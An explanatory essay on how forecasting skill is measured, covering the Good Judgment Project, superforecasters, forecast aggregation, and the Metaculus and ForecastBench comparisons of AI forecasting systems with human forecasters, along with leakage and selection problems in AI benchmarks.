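Tetlock's study measured how well experts usually predict, while the IARPA tournament tested how well people can predict when they try to win. From 2011 to 2015, the agency asked five university research teams the same questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Each team recruited its own forecasters, combined their probabilities however it liked, and sent IARPA a daily probability for every open question. IARPA scored these probabilities by Brier's method.

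The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting competition. Its volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). After two years its lead was so large that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*).

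### Training and teamwork

The Good Judgment Project assigned volunteers to training and teams at random, so it could tell whether these caused any improvement.

Some volunteers took an online course of about 45 minutes before the forecasting season. The course taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average estimates when they had several, extend existing trends, and watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, and others worked in online teams, where they shared news and criticized each other's reasoning.

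The table gives second-year Brier scores from *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scores use Brier's original scale, on which always forecasting 50% on yes/no questions gives a score of 0.5. The last row shows the superforecasters, the best 2% of the first year's volunteers.

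| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered the error scores of people working alone by 8% or 9%. Its effect on teams was less consistent, and in the first week the trained teams did slightly worse. Some of the "untrained" volunteers had taken a different course the year before, which probably made training look less useful than it was. Teamwork helped more than training, especially near the deadline, perhaps because members passed on late news.

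Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improved accuracy by about 10%, and that working in teams or prediction markets added about 10% more. Better methods of combining the forecasts improved on a plain average by 35%.

Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that over half of the gains from training, teams and elite groups came from reducing noise, meaning random variation in people's judgements. The researchers had expected training to work by correcting biases such as overconfidence. Inconsistent judgements had also made Goldberg's psychologists less accurate.

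The volunteers were well calibrated by the standards of Tetlock's earlier experts. Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 forecasts and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, or 1 point among trained people in teams. Their worst forecasts were the certain ones. When volunteers said 100% early in the forecasting period, they were right only about 70% of the time, and many did not revise these forecasts.

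### Does the skill last?

Among thousands of volunteers, some will have excellent records by luck. To test for this, the project put the best 60 from the first year into five teams of 12 and scored them on the second year's questions. If their success had been luck, their scores should have fallen back to the average, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Some experts the project consulted expected this.

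The superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin, and Mellers and colleagues found no sign of regression to the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same for a second year. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), which draws on Tetlock and Gardner's book, mentions some regression, but about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

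These two figures are hard to reconcile. On a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, they should average about 1.6 the following year, and only about a quarter should make the top 2% again. Forecasting scores may not follow a bell curve, but the gap between a quarter and 70% is large.

The elite teams probably explain part of the superforecasters' advantage. Superforecasters had able colleagues and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, averaging 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for people in ordinary teams. The project put all 60 into elite teams, so it had no equally good forecasters outside those teams for comparison.

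The correlation of 0.65 is better evidence that some people are reliably more accurate, because it was calculated from a group that included people who never joined an elite team. But some volunteers kept the same training and team arrangements in both years, which would make their scores in the two years more alike. In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a study of English public health practitioners, people's results in one tournament hardly predicted their results in the next, but only nine people took part in both.

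The better forecasters knew more about politics, scored higher on intelligence tests and were more willing to consider evidence against their own views. How often they updated their forecasts was the strongest single behavioral predictor of accuracy. Superforecasters also benefited from making fine distinctions between probabilities, as their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%.

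Even good forecasters have bad luck. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

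### Why pooled forecasts move toward 0 or 1

The project's largest gain came from how it combined forecasts. It averaged them, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records. It then pushed the average toward 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing.

Suppose three people think a peace treaty is as likely as not. Each then learns something different: one hears from a diplomat, one sees troops withdraw, and one reads that both governments need money. Each piece of news alone justifies raising the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but someone who knew all three facts would be more confident. If the facts are independent, their effects on the odds multiply:

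(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) = 12.7, or a probability of about 93%

If all three people had read the same newspaper article, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 70% would be the right forecast. Raising it to 93% would then worsen their average Brier score. If such treaties happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average on the 0-to-1 scale, and a forecast of 93% scores 0.26.

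The Good Judgment Project's rule allows for any case between these two:

Pooled odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ)^(a/n)

O₁ to Oₙ are the forecasters' odds, and the researchers estimate a from past questions. The treaty's probability stays at 70% when a is 1, rises to about 84% when a is 2, and reaches 93% when a is 3.

The project's data fit this explanation. Large crowds of people working alone needed a lot of extremizing, and ordinary teams needed less. The superforecasters needed none, because they had already shared what they knew.

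*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a second reason why average forecasts sit too close to 50%. Someone whose best estimate is 95% can err upward by at most five points but downward by far more, so random errors pull the average toward the middle.

Extremizing is risky because the researcher chooses the value of *a*, and a value that suits one set of questions may fail on another, as fitted weights from a small study can. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues also warn against extremizing forecasts of events whose past frequency is deceptively low.

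### Did superforecasters beat the CIA?

The best-known claim about superforecasters, repeated in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *Superforecasting*, is that they did 30% better than CIA analysts who had classified information. A small research consultancy looked for the evidence, and technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, call the claim a common misconception. (The first name is an online pseudonym.)

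One reader replied to their post that the figure became public when someone leaked it to the columnist David Ignatius. The published evidence is a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where staff with access to secrets traded contracts on future events. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 60 cents, the market's forecast is 60%.

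In the comparison, the Good Judgment Project's forecasts came from a pool that included thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The project weighted their forecasts by past accuracy, then extremized the combined forecast by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. A 2017 article by Mellers, Tetlock and others wrongly attributed the pool's result to superforecasters. After a long exchange with readers, the consultancy corrected the same mistake in its own post. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

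Goldstein and colleagues also chose this pooling method after seeing the results, because it was the most accurate of about twenty. This is another case of picking the best record, though a mild one, since several other methods were within 2% of it.

The larger problem is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's volunteer forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. So much of the 30% gap comes from the formula the project used to combine forecasts and from thin trading in the analysts' market.

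The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their own fields. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been betting on the price of the ruble.

The result is still impressive, because the volunteers had no access to secrets. But it doesn't show that superforecasters are better than experts. The consultancy found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it was unpublished. The forecasters won by about 3%.

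### Can anyone score forecasts of rare disasters?

Nassim Taleb, a former trader, argued in *The Black Swan* that rare, extreme events matter most. In 2022 he and several colleagues attacked the superforecasting research as a "masquerade" because they thought "sports-like" tournaments could not measure the risk of such events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the research was never meant to do that. IARPA had wanted better answers to questions that would soon be settled, and its question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

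Taleb's side has a strong point that Brier scores barely penalize underestimating rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, a tenfold underestimate. On the 0-to-1 scale, this raises the forecaster's expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% raises it by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. A tournament scored this way would hardly distinguish the first forecaster from someone who had the risk right.

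Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggest other scoring rules for such events, including the logarithmic score. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The tenfold underestimate adds about 0.014 to the average penalty, and the error of 60% for 50% adds about 0.020. But the auditor would need about a thousand independent questions before the gap between the 0.1% forecaster and an accurate one was twice its standard error, and there aren't that many for an event like nuclear war.

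Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, though nobody knows at what point they stop helping. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also accept that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to studying human extinction, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

Society has to judge how probable different disasters are to decide which precautions to take, even if nobody writes the numbers down. Someone can tell a frightening story about almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and guarding against every imagined disaster would be enormously expensive.

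Better forecasts of ordinary events could also give earlier warning of disasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if CIA briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether he would have been more likely to act if he had known the briefers' track records.

### Forecasts of AI progress

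In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI systems actually achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
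|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Events given a 10% chance should sometimes happen, but here four out of four did. The same advances in language models led to all four, though, so someone who underestimated those advances would have been wrong on every question, and the misses were not independent.

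The experts may have done better because they understood AI, or simply because they expected more progress in their own field. On green technology, expecting more progress made experts' forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more.

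Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

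The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term fears to trust. It found almost no relation between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term fears, so the results give little reason to prefer either the optimists or the pessimists about AI in 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

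Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for that year with the results. The forecasts were about right on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and fairly close on tests of software engineering and computer use. But they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Some respondents had based their forecasts on the test's difficulty instead of extending the past trend in scores. Many also expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, so they misjudged the companies more than AI.

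On February 23, 2026, the institute published a survey asking superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did.

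## How do AI systems do in forecasting tournaments, and can the scores be trusted?

The most reliable way to compare AI systems with good human forecasters is to ask both about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, has run tournaments like this since 2024. Its professional forecasters compete against "bots", programs that usually search the news and then prompt one or more language models for a probability.

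### Ten professionals and ten bots

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

Metaculus compares the two sides with a head-to-head score. For a yes/no question, the bots' score is:

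Score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

Each p is the probability that side gave to what happened, so the score is the difference between the two sides' logarithmic scores. If the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%, the bots score −13 if it happens and +41 if it doesn't (30% against 20%). A score of zero means the two sides did equally well.

The table gives the bots' average score in each tournament, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The third column shows what that score would mean on a yes/no question where the professionals gave the correct answer a 60% probability.

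| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 60% | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | No |

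The 0.26-point gap in summer 2026 is a statistical tie. If the two sides were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. But either side could still be about 6 points better, because Wilson's figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points. Even a 6-point lead for the professionals would be much smaller than their 20-point lead in 2025.

The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often larger, so the average makes the result look more even than it was.

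### Why Metaculus compared teams

For the main comparison, Metaculus pooled ten forecasters into a team on each side. On a yes/no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities, so one member's wild guess has little effect.

Metaculus chose the ten bots in spring by their results on questions the professionals did not answer. This is cross-validation applied to forecasters instead of formulas, so lucky answers on the selection questions could not inflate the team's score against the professionals.

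Comparing individuals makes the professionals look better. Nine of the ten finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Metaculus considers these rankings less reliable, because the more individuals it ranks, the more likely luck is to misplace one. The rankings also add up points over all questions, so a bot falls behind when it skips some. The bot Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average score among all people and bots in spring, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th.

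Pooling forecasts helps only if the forecasters are good. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to both people and bots. In spring 2026, people finished first and second and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 20 a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. (De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that came third in spring.) AI systems took the top two places when the summer Cup finished in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before.

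The win is impressive, but the spring Cup is a weaker test than the team comparison. It had only about fifty questions and many entrants, so luck had a large effect on who finished first.

Rankings in the Cup also depend on which forecasters are counted. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in the spring Cup, in the top 3% of a field of 1,130 people. But *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot was also 33rd among those 54, which is below the middle.

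### Betting on one outcome

Forecasters may improve their chances of winning a contest by misreporting their probabilities. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, use the 2024 US election as an example. In September 2024, many questions about the following year depended on who would win, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. An honest forecaster would allow for both results, while a gambler would pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate were certain to win.

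Their model of this uses a hidden coin toss. If it lands heads, every question in the contest has a two-thirds chance of resolving "yes", and if tails, one-third. Before anyone sees the coin, the honest forecast is 50% on every question. The table shows each forecaster's expected logarithmic score per question. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Forecast on every question | Heads | Tails | Average |
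|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

An honest forecaster competing against two gamblers has the best average score but, given enough questions, will almost always finish second, while each gambler wins about half the time. In practice, the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers that gave the best chance of winning, even where they were not the most accurate.

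Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current AI forecasters gamble in this way. But even if nobody intends it, when hundreds of systems compete, some will be overconfident in a direction that turns out to be right, and they will rise to the top of the leaderboard. The remedy is to score forecasters over several separate periods, so that one election can't determine the ranking. The Metaculus bot team has now come close to the professionals in two successive tournaments, and its forecast is a median, which gives little weight to any single bot that gambles.

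### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that scores AI systems on new questions as the answers come in. Its index runs up to 100 for a perfect forecaster and gives 50 to someone who always says 50%. The examples given by Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, fit a simple formula:

Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The table gives his figures for autumn 2026 and the Brier scores they imply.

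| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialized AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | Over 61 | About 0.15 |

Harford describes 68.9 as a typical superforecaster's score, but the institute's benchmark is the median of the superforecasters' forecasts. Such a pooled forecast is usually more accurate than a single superforecaster's, so the AI system has matched a higher standard than his description suggests.

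In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. It trailed the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, it would fall at least that far behind by chance about 41% of the time. The figures for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%, which makes a small human lead over them more plausible.

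The main weakness of this comparison is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. One way to do this is to compare one forecaster's scores on both sets of questions. If a simple program scored 0.20 on the 2024 questions and 0.15 on the 2026 ones, the new questions look easier by 0.05, and an analyst can add that to the scores of systems that answered only the new ones. But questions that are easier for the program may not be easier for superforecasters. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new superforecasts in fall 2026.

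Many of the questions are also unlike those a government would ask. About half are meant to come from databases, using fixed templates. In the collection that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts and followed one of two templates. One was whether a country would have more of some kind of violent event in the next 30 days than its recent average. Meehl would have expected a formula to do well on these. In the provisional rankings as of July, 17 AI entries were above the superforecasters on database questions.

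The institute takes its other questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and considers them a better test of judgement because many are about one-off events. In July Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on these questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of them, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever, are just as easy to answer from records. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but the example is fair.

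### Copying the crowd

ForecastBench gives AI systems the current market price with each market question. A system can therefore score well by repeating the price, which combines the opinions of everyone who has traded.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they were given. By August 11, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse on market questions than those prices. Once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, none had beaten the prices. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

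A program with no AI that repeated the market price would have beaten 442 entrants and done about as well as the superforecasters, so a model can match them on market questions by copying the price. Some models did almost exactly that. According to Good Judgment, the institute itself had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market's.

An AI system can copy human forecasts even when it isn't given the market price. Paleka and colleagues point out that since May 2023, people on the prediction site Manifold had been betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning. A model might have read that page in training or find it with a search. They propose openly giving every system the market forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it. By that standard, AI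 forecasters have shown little so far. Harford reports that they do no better or worse than the market at forecasting interest rate decisions.

### Why tests on past events mislead

Live questions can take months to resolve, so researchers often test a new system on past events and tell it to answer as if it were, for example, 2023. Like an AI trading agent tested on old prices, the system can accidentally receive information from the future, in at least three ways.

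The choice of questions can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2025 testing a forecaster on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester already knows the answer in 2025, it must be "no". The forecaster can work this out without knowing anything about her health. If a test contains only questions that resolved by January 2024, and one asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be "yes".

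They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known test by Halawi and colleagues had this flaw, and at least 10% in another by Tao and colleagues. The 3.8% could not have changed the result much, because a system that scored a perfect zero on those questions instead of a Brier score of 0.20 would improve its average by less than 0.008.

The problem is much worse when researchers write their questions from old news reports, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question, from a set by Dai and colleagues, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so a forecaster who knew where the questions came from should say "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set were too specific in this way, though they call this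 figure subjective. They also trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and gave it no news. On later questions with four possible answers, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Search engines are the second source of leaks. Researchers often let a system search the web but ask for only pages published before the forecast date. But pages can be edited without their dates changing. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, one result dated January 2024 mentioned the prize. Correctly dated results can also leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 put the city's virology institute near the top, though the institute became famous only with the pandemic a year later. Paleka and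 colleagues give no estimate of how often this happens. It is safer to search a collection of pages saved before the forecast date.

Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but it is only approximate. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly answered that the two had met on November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions that resolved after the model's release, but a new model has few of those.

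### Measuring the leak

The usual check for memorized answers is whether a model scores much better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check does not work. They tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still failed the check because they did better on the older questions.

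The likely reason is that a model's training data is more informative about the world near its cutoff. A model trained on data up to June will forecast July better than December, even if its data covers neither month. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from memorized outcomes, however many questions a researcher collects.

They also show that a little memory goes a long way. In their model, a leak pulls a forecast part of the way towards the true answer:

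Forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

A leak of strength w moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Suppose an event happened and an honest forecast would have been 40%, with a squared error of 0.36. A leak of w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the error to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the possible gain. If the honest forecast had been 95%, the error would have been only 0.0025, leaving almost nothing to gain. So leaks inflate scores most on surprising events that the training data covered well.

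Measuring the leak requires a comparison from outside the test. One option is to check whether the model's errors jump at its training cutoff. Without leakage, errors should rise gradually as events get later. The training data can't contain answers from after the cutoff, so a sudden jump at that date points to leakage.

The other option is to use a second model with an earlier cutoff, which can't have memorized any of the answers. The numbers here are invented.

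| Model | Brier score before the first model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Model with an earlier cutoff | 0.21 | 0.23 | +0.02 |

Both models do worse on the later questions, and the second model's decline can only come from losing legitimate knowledge. Subtracting that decline from the first model's leaves 0.03, the estimated leak, so the first model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.18 instead of 0.15. This works only if both models' forecasts would have worsened at the same rate without a leak. If the second model were too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the estimate would overstate the leak.

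Zhang and Stadie's methods detected leaks of known size that they had planted in pairs of test models. Among leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models looked suspicious on the usual check but showed no significant leak, though the methods could have missed small ones. A test on past events can therefore be useful if the researchers also measure leakage.

### The claims of 2024

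Several research groups reported in 2024 that language models could forecast about as well as people. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi and colleagues) and *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (Phan and colleagues) both relied on past questions and date-restricted searches.

Paleka and colleagues admit they can't prove that these flaws raised the scores. Live results from the same period are a better reason to doubt the scores. From July to September 2024, the Metaculus professionals beat the team of bots by 11.3 points. This doesn't quite contradict the papers, because they compared their systems with the crowds on forecasting sites, which are weaker opponents than a team of professionals. But Astral Codex Ten describes a Metaculus chart on which AI models were still only approaching the site's crowd in May 2026. The much weaker models of 2024 had probably not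 matched that crowd, unless the software around them made up the difference.

The live results of 2026 do not have these problems. Nobody knew the answers when the bots made their forecasts, so the bots could not have remembered them or found them in a misdated page. In the Metaculus tournaments, the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, though both could look up prices on other sites. The pooled forecasts of the best bots are now about as accurate as those of a group of professionals on questions that resolve within a few months. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems.

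### If and because

AI systems may do less well on conditional forecasts, such as predicting a policy's effects. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about cause and effect. Suppose a forecaster says the economy is more likely to be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. That could be true even if electing them doesn't harm the economy, because a weak economy in 2026 would both help them win and continue into the next year.

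Researchers can't rerun an election to see what a different decision would have caused, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a civilization-building strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what it caused, then score an AI system's forecasts against those results. It is unclear how well skill at forecasting a game carries over to real policies.

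AI forecasters and people are also weak at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI had solved one of these famous open questions in mathematics by November.

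## Which lessons carry over to other claims about AI capability?

Most claims about AI concern tasks other than forecasting. Companies say that their systems write software, prove theorems or do office work, tasks that produce a program, a proof or a document instead of a probability. An auditor can still ask most of the questions that Gilbert asked about Finley and that Cowles asked about the newsletters. Some of the answers differ, because an AI system is easier to test than a person and goes out of date much faster.

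### How well do people do?

Researchers usually test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A score of 70% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of human performance on visual tests, checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline. Of the other 49, only one stated a time limit and only one stated the screen's resolution. Someone with ten seconds to find a street sign in a photograph will do worse than someone who can zoom in for a minute, so most of the 49 baselines are hard to interpret too.

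Developers could fix much of this by reporting more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, tells developers to report how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Microsoft's study of doctors reported most of this, so readers know that the doctors had to work without references.

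Two recent tests of paid work use a demanding baseline, which is work that a client or an employer would accept. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project, such as an animation or a building design, with what a paid professional delivered. At first the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. A second professional wouldn't match the first every time either, so a human would also score below 100%.

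The other test comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the group's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The following month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors to those two. None met the standard for an employee, though the successors lead Epoch's index of general ability.

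### The attempts nobody sees

An AI company can create Cowles's best-of-11 problem by itself if it tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result.

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

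P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and submit only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A lead of that size means winning about 64% of the votes against a lower-rated model.

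Luck can't account for all of a 100-point rating gain from entering several versions of a model and keeping the best. If a company entered ten identical models and each received 1,000 votes against equal opponents, their ratings would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best would be rated about 17 points too high. A gain of 100 points requires versions that really differ, so the company does end up with a model that voters like better. But rivals who could enter only one version had no such choice, and a version chosen for pleasing voters may be no better at anything else. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove the luck, and publishing the number of versions entered would show how much selection took place.

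In mathematics, outsiders usually don't know how many problems an AI system failed to solve. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and built a test to supply the denominator.

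Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026 he chose 68 open conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting. Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four settled none.

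Adamczewski and Bloom also enforced their rules against the winner, Astra. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they had used another model's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. When they recalculated the costs, one of Astra's solutions came to $405, and they disqualified it. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each solution. That figure helps anyone deciding whether to try the system on another problem, and a list of successes could not have provided it.

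### Has the model seen the answers?

Meehl insisted on testing a formula with new cases. For a language model, that means tasks whose answers were not in its training data, and the tester often can't see that data.

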